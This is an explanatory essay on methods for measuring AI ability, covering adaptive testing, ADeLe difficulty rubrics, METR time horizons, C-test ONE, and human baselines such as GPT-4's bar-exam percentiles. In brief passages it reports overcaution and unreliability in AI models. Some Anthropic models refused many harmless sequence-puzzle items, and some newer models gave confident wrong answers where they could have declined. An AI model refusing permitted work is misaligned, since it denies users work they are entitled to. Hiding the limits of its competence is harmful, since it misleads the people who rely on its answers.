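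In the Rasch model, the information from an item is P(1 − P), where P is the test-taker's chance of success. Information is highest, at 0.25, when the test-taker is equally likely to pass or fail. At a 98% chance of success it is only about 0.02, because a pass was already expected. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.3 takes about 44 items that the test-taker has a 50% chance of passing, or about 570 items with a 98% chance.

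Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried adaptive testing on 38 language models. They used 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese examination for medical students. The questions aren't public, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. The difficulty of each question came from the answers of more than 40,000 students. Each model took the whole set and an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of about 0.3.

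The adaptive test used 37 items on average, or 1.3% of the full set, and cut the average testing time from almost seven hours to about eight minutes. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set. The two sets of estimates typically differed by 0.15 units, on a scale where the models ranged from about −0.8 to 2.25.

Most of the reduction in test length came from accepting a less precise estimate. In a simulation with the same questions, Zheng and colleagues compared adaptive selection with random selection. To reach nearly the same standard error, the adaptive test needed 58 questions and the random test needed 89. Adaptive selection therefore used about a third fewer questions than random selection, but a random test that stopped at that precision would still have used 97% fewer than the full set.

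The strongest models needed the longest tests. OpenAI's o1 answered 73 items, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 23. The hardest question in the set had a difficulty of 1.44 and o1 had an ability of about 2.25, so the program had no well-matched items for it. The short test's standard error of 0.3 is also too large to separate close competitors such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since o1 was only 0.08 units ahead on the full set. Zheng and colleagues report that the short test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full one, but with that much error, this is very unlikely to happen again.

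There are other ways to shorten a test. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two. TinyBenchmarks estimates a model's score on a full benchmark from a small selection of its items, and metabench used results from more than 5,000 language models to pick informative items from six benchmarks. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) estimates a model's ability from the length of its written reasoning as well as its right and wrong answers, and needs fewer items than a method that uses only the answers.

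Someone who only wants to know whether a model is above a certain level can stop even sooner. In a sequential pass/fail test, the program chooses items that are informative near the cut score and stops once the result is clear enough. One common stopping rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose a competent model passes 80% of items at the required level and an incompetent one passes 50%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of competence by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the tester accepts about a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, the test stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction. Seven correct answers in a row are enough to pass and four wrong answers in a row to fail, but a model close to the borderline needs more items.

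### Do models fail in the expected order?

All these savings depend on the order of difficulty. Giving a strong model only hard items provides no direct evidence that it can do the easy ones. In the medical study, the order came from students, and Zheng and colleagues checked only the students' answers for signs that one main ability explained the results. The close match between the short and full tests doesn't show that the order holds for models, because most of the questions were within 0.4 units of the average difficulty. The models could have found them in a quite different order of difficulty without much effect on the estimates.

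*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known direct test. The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, questions about the location of cities, science questions, and transformations of text and data. They rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it, and put each question to the models in 15 wordings.

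On average, models answered fewer questions correctly as the difficulty for people rose, and the correlation was high in almost every case. But the models were not reliable even on easy questions. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% on the easiest items in any of the five areas, after an allowance for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues mention models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", though they might succeed if the user wrote the sum with a plus sign.

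The newer models in the study also gave fewer non-answers and more wrong answers. They didn't decline harder questions more often, so users couldn't rely on refusals to tell where a model's competence ended. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as difficult.

This is strong evidence against trusting people's sense of what is easy, at least for models of that period, but weaker evidence that no order exists. The difficulty scores came from what people, mostly non-experts, expected to find hard, and a model might have its own stable order in which some short anagrams are harder than some long sums. A tester could use that order instead, though it would depend on which models took the test. The study also left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, as most of today's leading systems do.

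Some newer results are more favourable. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* reports that the reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 made no mistakes on a reading-comprehension test. People and the older systems Bard and Gemini made more errors on items about reciprocal actions, in which two people do something to each other, and an older model, Llama-2-70b, was less confident on these items. So some of the same things were hard for both people and older models. But this was one narrow task, and a perfect score can't show the order in which a model would fail.

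Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. It also solved about 22% of a set of FrontierMath problems, slightly more than the average team of human mathematicians. On ProofGrid, however, it was consistently in the bottom half of 24 models, and on one proof-writing task it scored 6% while o3, a related model, scored 22%. Its success at hard competition problems was a poor guide to its success at writing formal proofs, so a model's level on one series can't be taken as its level of reasoning in general. These results don't show that o4-mini failed easy items and passed hard ones within a single series, because the two kinds of task may need different abilities.

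Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write proofs containing a faulty step that they reject when shown it on its own. Even leading models did this. The result still fits an ordered series if judging a single step counts as an easier item than writing a whole proof. But a tester who sees a model reject the faulty step can't conclude that the model will avoid that mistake in longer work.

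### What happens to "competent up to level 4"

The claim that a model is competent up to level 4 also covers levels 1 to 3, often with little testing of them. Suppose a test has five levels and a model succeeds on 96% of tasks at level 1, 80% at level 2, 97% at level 3, 93% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. An examiner who requires 90% and starts at level 4 finds that the model passes there and fails at level 5, and so reports that it is competent up to level 4. A user with 1,000 level-2 tasks then expects at most about 70 failures, because those tasks should be easier than the ones at level 4, but the model fails about 200.

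Binet and Simon had a similar problem with a six-year-old girl who failed two of the four-year tasks, four of the five-year tasks and five of the six-year tasks. They could hardly place her on the scale, except perhaps at the level of a three-year-old. She had a very weak memory and couldn't repeat sentences or digits, which many of the tasks required, so her age level would have been a poor guide to what else she could do.

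For a medical model, the errors may matter much more. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can answer complex questions and still lack basic knowledge that is critical for safety. An adaptive test is badly suited to finding such gaps, because it gives a model fewer easy questions the better the model does. Partly for this reason, they recommend their test for screening and monitoring models, but not as a replacement for clinical validation.

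A tester can check the claim by testing the lower levels too, but the ordered series then saves far fewer questions. If a model passes 30 randomly chosen level-2 items without a failure, the tester can rule out a failure rate above 10% at that level with 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 items without a failure, or 900 for levels 1 to 3 together. This testing gives a separate success rate for each level, which is accurate even if the levels are in the wrong order.

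The tester should also look at which items the model fails. If it fails a scattered 5% of level-2 items, and different ones each time, a success rate describes the problem well enough. If nearly all the failures are sums with negative numbers, the success rate is misleading, because a user with many such sums will see an error rate far above 5%. The report should then say that the model is competent up to level 4 except on sums with negative numbers.

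## Can difficulty be defined without ranking the models that take the test?

Benchmark authors often call an item hard because current models fail it, which makes difficulty depend on the models as much as on the item. Suppose a test includes a long calculation and a question about an obscure historical figure. One year, 20% of models get the calculation right and 60% get the history question right. Two years later, on the same test, the figures are 95% and 70%, because developers have trained models to reason at length but have taught them few additional obscure facts. The calculation used to be the harder item and is now the easier one.

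IRT solves part of this problem by allowing for the strength of the models that took the test. But this works only if roughly the same items are hard for all the models. If the order of difficulty is different for reasoning models, the estimated difficulties depend on how many reasoning models are in the sample. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities behind many benchmark scores. One team found three such abilities in language models, and another found only one.

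IRT also can't estimate the difficulty of an item that no model has solved, because any sufficiently high difficulty fits the results. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, argues that a scale calibrated on current models or on people therefore becomes circular or soon can't measure the stronger systems that evaluators want to test.

The alternative is to fix an item's difficulty before any of the tested models see it. Researchers still have to check that models fail more often as this difficulty rises, but now they could find that models don't. If a new kind of model easily solved the "hard" items, IRT would re-estimate their difficulty and the scale would shift. On a fixed scale, their difficulty would stay the same, and researchers could see that the definition of difficulty didn't suit that model. Three recent projects fix difficulty this way, using written rubrics,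 the time people need, and the effort needed to describe the solution.

### ADeLe: levels from written rubrics

ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) rates how much each test item demands of different abilities. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that ADeLe appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. Lexin Zhou led both this work and the study of unreliable models described in the previous section. The figures below come from the preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), which has the same title as the *Nature* paper.

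The method has 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. Each rubric describes every level and gives three example items for it. In a well-known psychology puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

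The other two rubrics cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability. One is how unusual the item is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other is volume. A question with ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, needs no more skill at arithmetic than a question with one, but a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Without a rubric for volume, the longer question would look like a test of harder arithmetic.

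Rating thousands of items by hand would be slow, so the researchers had GPT-4o use the rubrics to rate 16,108 items on all 18 scales. The items came from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Fifteen language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek then answered them.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to those rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B on knowledge of natural science, 3,785 items qualify and the ability is 4.3. The model should therefore succeed more often than not at level 4 and much more often at level 2, but a score of 4.3 doesn't mean it is reliable at every level below that.

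Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of those items correctly. If someone added 500 copies of every level-5 item, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability score of 4.3 would stay the same. Adding a sixteenth model to the study wouldn't change the 4.3 either, because the calculation uses only one model's answers. The score is therefore close to a location on Glaser's continuum.

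Ability scores above 5 are less certain because the battery has few good items at that level and the best models still pass many of them. The researchers also assumed, when fitting the curves, that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20, which partly determines where a strong model's curve crosses 50%.

The levels also help explain why studies of the same ability can disagree. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary from one of the institutions involved, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. The benchmark drawn from a civil service examination is meant to measure logical reasoning, but its items also make considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a low score could have several causes.

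### Do the levels predict success?

A scale of difficulty should help predict which items a model will fail. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a simple statistical predictor for each of the 15 language models. It estimated the model's chance of success on an item from the item's 18 levels and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One used averages of numerical representations of the words, and the other was a small Llama model with extra training for the task.

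Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to an item the model passed than to one it failed, if someone picks one of each at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Items to predict | Rubric levels | Word averages | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
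| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the rubric levels were no better than the trained Llama model's, although they took far less compute once GPT-4o had rated the items. They were better on unfamiliar material, where a predictor can't rely on having seen similar questions. Their probabilities were also more accurate on new benchmarks, off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama predictor.

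The advantage almost disappeared for o1, the strongest model, with an AUROC on new benchmarks of 0.71 for the rubric levels and 0.70 for the Llama predictor. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for strong models mainly to a shortage of very hard items, which would have given the predictors more of o1's failures to learn from. That explanation is plausible, and the problem has probably got worse because today's leading models are much stronger than o1.

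These results support the levels more than they support the ability scores. Each predictor learned from thousands of a model's past answers how to combine the 19 numbers. Its success doesn't show that just comparing an ability of 4.3 with a demand of 4 would predict as well, although that comparison makes the scores easy to read.

Microsoft's summary says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figure in the preprint is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUROC isn't the share of predictions that are correct. On tasks left out of training, the AUROC was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Llama.

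### The people behind the rubrics

The levels depend on who wrote the rubrics, though not on which models take the test. Zhou and colleagues decided how many scales to use (18), what belongs on each and where each level begins. They accept that every such list of abilities reflects a culture. They also tried to make the levels comparable across scales by tying each level to the share of people who would succeed, which makes people an implicit norm group (the next section examines this).

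Five of the paper's authors checked the annotations by rating 50 items for each rubric. Three of them rated each item, then discussed their differences and agreed on a level. The researchers measured agreement with an index that is 1 if raters always choose the same level and about 0 if they choose at random. The index averaged 0.83 among the human raters before discussion. It averaged 0.86 between their agreed levels and GPT-4o's, with a low of 0.75 across the rubrics.

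Many researchers count anything above 0.7 on this index as good agreement, but that is lenient for a six-level scale. By the usual formula, two raters who were always exactly one level apart would still score about 0.83. The index is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o applied the rubrics roughly as the authors did, but not that it usually chose the same level. Because the human raters were authors, the check can't show whether outsiders would understand the rubrics the same way.

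GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested. If it tended to assign high levels to tasks it did badly on, difficulty would again depend on the performance of a model taking the test. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks, but this bias is probably not the reason, because it was also the most predictable when using the two predictors that never used its ratings.

The tested models also influence the scale through the choice of items. To avoid too many trivial items, the researchers used only benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's generation scored below 75%. This affects how many items there are at each level, and so where the scale can measure precisely, but it doesn't change the level of any item. There were too few easy items for the weakest models and too few hard ones for the strongest.

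### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures difficulty more simply, by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which combined tasks from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 new short ones. The full set ranged from about a second to 16 hours of human work.

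For most tasks, METR hires people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long, because the square root of 2 × 8 is 4. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times from such attempts, so it uses experts' estimates or times from the runs that checked whether the task worked.

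An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and software that lets it act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and s sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. The formula is the item response curve with human time in place of estimated difficulty.

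METR also reports the 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. With a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour if s is 1, but 15 minutes if s is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability on short tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

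In 2025 the leading models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR expanded its tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but the best models soon succeeded on most of those too. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper limit was so high because the model failed so few of the longest tasks that curves crossing 50% at 12 hours and at 40 hours fit its results almost equally well.

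METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Its latest evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the evaluation uses a new suite with much longer tasks and puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, so it would grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

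### How to read a time horizon

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success on each such task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for GPT-5. The horizon is still a fair summary of the whole suite, but a user with one specific task can't tell from its length which third it belongs to.

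METR also cautions that nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that a computer can score the results automatically. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though often with less reliable data. Horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, but from different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

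Like ADeLe, METR has to distinguish difficult work from a large amount of work. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because different people could work on them separately. For METR, a long task is one that can't easily be divided, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

METR's scale is relative to the people it timed rather than to other AI models, so adding a new model to the results doesn't change any other model's horizon. Those people are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they start each task without background on it. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and says its times probably overstate how long experts need for similar work in their own jobs.

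If METR had hired people who took twice as long on every task, every horizon would double and no conclusion about relative progress would change. In practice, the difference in speed between two people varies by task. An engineer who knows a program well might take ten minutes to fix a bug that takes a contractor two hours, but have no such advantage on a task that is new to both. If such engineers set the reference times, some tasks would be rated easier and others would stay the same, and a model's horizon could change in a way that no single conversion factor would correct.

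The choice of tasks also matters. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to the WeirdML benchmark, using an AI model's predictions of how long people would need. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 37.7 hours, compared with METR's figures of two to three hours and 12 hours. The growth rates are more alike, since the WeirdML horizon doubles about every five months. A statement that a model "has a 12-hour horizon" is incomplete without the suite and the source of the times. (A later section asks whether equal steps along such a scale stand for equal gains in ability.)

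### C-test ONE: difficulty in bits

Both methods are hard to apply at the top of the scale. For ADeLe, someone has to write harder items, and for METR, people have to spend weeks on a task or estimate how long they would take. C-test ONE, the test in Hernández-Orallo's paper, is an attempt to generate items that have a known difficulty and that no current model can solve. Hernández-Orallo also co-authored ADeLe.

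Each item is a sequence to continue. A simple one might begin "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which lists the Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The test-taker has to find the rule and give the next five terms, and gets credit only if all five are right.

The definition of difficulty comes from a branch of computer science that measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In the 1970s Leonid Levin added the time the program takes to run. Someone could find the right program by trying every possible one. If it is 30 bits long, there are about a billion programs of that length (2 to the power 30). If each one needs about a thousand steps (2 to the power 10), the search takes about a trillion steps (2 to the power 40). Levin's measure is the exponent, 30 + 10, or 40 bits, so each extra bit doubles the number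 of steps in the search.

C-test ONE replaces the programming language with English and the computer with a language model, which Hernández-Orallo calls the reference machine. It measures a description's length in bits, by how improbable its words are under the model. A word with a probability of one in eight adds three bits, and one with a probability of about one in a thousand adds ten. The model calculates these probabilities given the visible terms of the sequence, so a description is short if those terms make it likely. The running steps are the tokens, or word fragments, that the model generates before it finishes its answer.

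difficulty = cost of the cheapest description found + log₂(tokens written)

One item alternates between three lists: Michelin stars, the basic tastes and the days of the week. Its 13 visible terms include only four tastes, and the next term is the fifth, "umami". Without a hint, the main reference model, Qwen3-14B, wrongly went back to "sweet". It failed again with the hint "basic tastes" but continued the sequence correctly with "5 basic tastes". That hint adds 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens the model wrote add 10.2, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits. Several of the tested models made the same mistake as Qwen3-14B, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right on all three attempts.

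### How a weak model can set a hard test

A small model can validate an item that much stronger models can't solve, because it starts with the solution. Someone with a calculator can multiply two large prime numbers and challenge others to recover them from the product. They know the answer without being any good at finding prime factors. Similarly, a model may be able to follow a complicated rule that it could never discover.

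In C-test ONE, a mid-sized model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule and writes it in English. It then follows the rule several times to produce the sequence, and the item is kept only if the results agree. Next, the test checks for rival rules. The letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c, if the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times. They could also continue with d, if every letter after a appears twice. The test shows more terms until no rival is about as simple as the intended rule, and drops the item if that never happens. Finally, the reference model is given the visible terms with various hints or full rules. If any of these leads it to the right continuation, the item is certified, and the simplest one that worked sets its difficulty.

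Gemini generated 151 items in this way. Of these, 107 gave consistent sequences, 71 of those had no simple rival, and Qwen3-14B certified 51 of the 71. Twelve models, from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5.6 Sol, then attempted each item three times. The models succeeded less often on items that were harder by this definition, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67).

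Much simpler measures did almost as well. The number of characters in Gemini's original rule gave a correlation of −0.68. Leaving out the running steps changed the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78, so Levin's addition made almost no difference for these items. Hernández-Orallo keeps it partly because it may matter more for tasks that need far more computation. Difficulty in bits does depend less than a character count on how wordy the original rule was, because it comes from a search for the description with the lowest value. But the search doesn't try every description, so a lower one may exist and each difficulty is an upper limit.

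With ability again defined as the difficulty at which a model has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.6 Sol is at about 160 bits and Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 87. For the ten tested models that Epoch lists, ability had a rank correlation of +0.76 with the ECI, so C-test ONE puts models in roughly the same order as a wide range of other benchmarks. That is encouraging for a test made only of sequences, but ten models is a small sample. The ECI is also a relative scale, so agreement with it can't confirm that the bits mean anything in absolute terms.

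The figures for some Anthropic models need especially careful interpretation. These models refused many items, perhaps because their safety filters flagged the odd sequences as attempts to bypass them. Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass refused requests to another model, and estimates that that model wrote about two fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1.

The evidence is thinnest for the very hard items, which are the main reason for building the test. The fitted curve puts GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate below one third from about 190 bits upwards, and only ten items lie in that range, the hardest at 380 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, but with so few items its true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. For seven of the ten, none of the six strongest models succeeded on a majority of attempts, although Qwen3-14B could continue all of them once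 it had a suitable description. This is good evidence that a weak model can certify items too hard for much stronger ones, but the test does not yet provide a precise scale for measuring future models.

### The reference model inside the bits

The definition of difficulty depends on the reference model's knowledge, but not on the results of people or the tested models. The item about tastes has a difficulty of 41.8 bits when Qwen3-14B is the reference and 74.9 bits when the reference is the smaller Qwen3-8B, which needed a longer hint. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning couldn't continue the sequence even with the full rule, so the test excludes the item when that model is the reference.

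Changing the reference model can reverse which of two items counts as harder. One item's difficulty is 11 bits under Qwen3-14B and 84 under Phi-4-reasoning, while another's is 97 under Qwen3-14B and 12 under Phi-4-reasoning. The correlation between difficulty and success also weakens with the other references, to −0.72 for Phi-4-reasoning and −0.53 for Qwen3-8B, which certified only 32 items, few of them hard.

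The tested models' abilities are much less sensitive to the choice of reference. The twelve models rank in nearly the same order under all three references, with correlations from 0.92 to 0.99, apparently because differences over single items average out across the test. The scale does differ, with abilities about 1.46 times as high under Qwen3-8B as under Qwen3-14B. Reports of ability in bits should therefore name the reference, and claims about the difficulty of a single item need more caution.

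A reference model also shouldn't take its own test, because it can solve every item it certifies when given some description, and often without one. Hernández-Orallo compared Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning on 28 items that both had certified. Each model's successes and failures matched its own difficulty figures better than the other's, though the effect was clear for Qwen3-14B and small for Phi-4-reasoning. The twelve tested models matched both sets of figures about equally well. He therefore kept the reference models out of the main results.

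The bits are also hard to interpret. An ADeLe level has a written description, and a time horizon refers to work that people recognise, but an ability of 160 bits only measures how well a model does on sequence puzzles written in English and drawn mostly from Western culture. A hospital or a software company couldn't use that number to tell which of its tasks the model can do without first calculating their difficulty in the same way, and Hernández-Orallo leaves anything other than sequences to future work.

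## Can people serve as the reference group for AI scores?

Most readers have a better sense of what people can do than of what a score in bits or a rank among models means. People as a group also change much more slowly than AI models. In the best-known comparison of a model with people, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam, the test law graduates take to become lawyers. OpenAI put GPT-4's score in the top 10% of test-takers and that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom 10%.

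### One bar exam score, several percentiles

The Uniform Bar Exam has a multiple-choice half and a written half, made up of essays and longer tasks, each worth 200 points. GPT-4 earned 158 points on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298.

The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its own. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure roughly matches an unofficial chart for people who took the Illinois exam in February. Most February candidates have already failed the exam the previous July, so they are a weak group. Their median score was about 264, compared with about 282 for July candidates. Martínez then compared GPT-4's score with those of stronger groups:

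| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 45th percentile follows from the figure for first-time candidates. Martínez estimates that out of 100 of them, 62 score below GPT-4 and 31 score below 270, the most common cut score. That leaves 69 who pass, and 31 of those 69, or 45%, do worse than GPT-4. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the figure its own table lists for a score of 300.)

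These lower percentiles are also estimates. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from New York's pass rate. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test reject his conclusion. But whatever the exact figures, people who mostly failed the last exam are a poor norm group for judging how a model compares with lawyers. OpenAI's broader claim of a large improvement is still well supported, since Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at only the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates.

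Whether GPT-4 passed doesn't depend on any of these groups. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, the paper by the team that ran the test, gives it 297 points. Cut scores range from 260 in states such as Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, so it passed in all of them by at least 24 points. (The next section covers how people set cut scores.)

GPT-4's pass is also less sensitive to grading errors than its percentile. Two team members, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the written answers by comparing them with good answers published by state examiners. Martínez objects that they had no official rubric and no training as bar examiners, and that they didn't grade blind at first. If they gave GPT-4 nine points too many, it would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half, but its total would still be 288 or 289, which is a pass everywhere.

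However, the pass alone doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with the people who passed, which a law firm might want to know. About 85% of them did better than GPT-4 on the written half, which Martínez considers closer to a lawyer's daily work than the multiple-choice questions.

The same grade can also correspond to different percentiles in different subjects. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on two advanced exams for US high-school students, in chemistry and calculus. That score put it between the 71st and 88th percentiles in chemistry but between the 43rd and 59th in calculus, because a larger share of calculus students earn top grades. In biology it got the highest possible grade, but OpenAI's chart shows it at the 85th percentile because 15% of students get that grade.

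### What a sound human baseline requires

Thousands of people take the bar exam every year under official conditions. Most AI benchmarks have no such group, so researchers have to recruit people to take the test. Those people's scores are called a human baseline.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a good baseline as one in which a large sample of people does the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary education. For each of ten broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, researchers would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms and how uncertain that figure is.

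The education requirement makes a large difference. Suppose 40% of adults didn't finish secondary school, and a system outperforms all of them but only half of the rest. That system would be at the 50th percentile of the group Burnell and colleagues recommend but the 70th percentile of all adults. They chose educated adults because they want to know how well systems will do real work, which often depends on schooling.

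It is hard to give people and AI systems the same tools. Many systems come with built-in tools, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because its parts are often hard to separate. Psychologists usually restrict tools when they test people. If only the system has a calculator, comparing their arithmetic scores shows little about whether the person or the system is better at arithmetic.

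In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines that AI researchers actually use. As Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, summarise it, the review found small samples of whoever was available, people and models tested on different items, and no estimates of uncertainty. (Wei is also one of Romero's co-authors.)

Some newer benchmarks have similar problems. *TASE* (2025), a test of how well models handle the details of written language, bases its "gold standard" of human performance on three native speakers each of Chinese, English and Korean. Each speaker answered 200 questions per task, which measures those three people well but gives little idea of how much speakers differ. If speakers' scores have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, the average of three people has a 95% margin of error of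 about 25 points. With 30 people, the margin is less than 4 points.

*StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, used 30 adults. They all answered the same 60 items without calculators, internet or sketches, and the researchers scored their answers in the same way as the models'. The paper notes that these volunteers can't show how good people in general are. That caution is right, because the small margin of error in the example above covers only chance differences in who is selected. It doesn't account for the bias that arises if the volunteers are mostly better educated than the people they represent.

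Borrowing results from older studies is cheaper, but people and AI may not have been given the same items. *CogArena* (2026) tests AI agents on psychology experiments and takes most of its human baselines from the original participants' data. Its visual recognition task, however, uses images that are probably easier to recognise than the original study's photographs. People would probably do better on the new images too, so the comparison favours the agents. The researchers plan to replace all the borrowed baselines by testing people on their own versions of the tasks.

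Readers can spot such problems only if the report describes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

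### The whole world as the norm group

Romero and colleagues want to avoid depending on whichever people a benchmark's authors happened to recruit. They propose measuring every item against the same norm group, everyone alive. An item's difficulty would then be

difficulty = −log_B(share of the world's population that would succeed)

The base, B, sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, each level is ten times rarer than the one before:

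| Share of people who would succeed | Level |
|---|---|
| everyone | 0 |
| 50% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.001% | 5 |

Only about 80,000 of the world's eight billion people could solve an item at level 5. (Elsewhere in the paper, Romero and colleagues use a version of the formula that puts every item half a level higher, so anyone comparing levels has to check which version they come from.)

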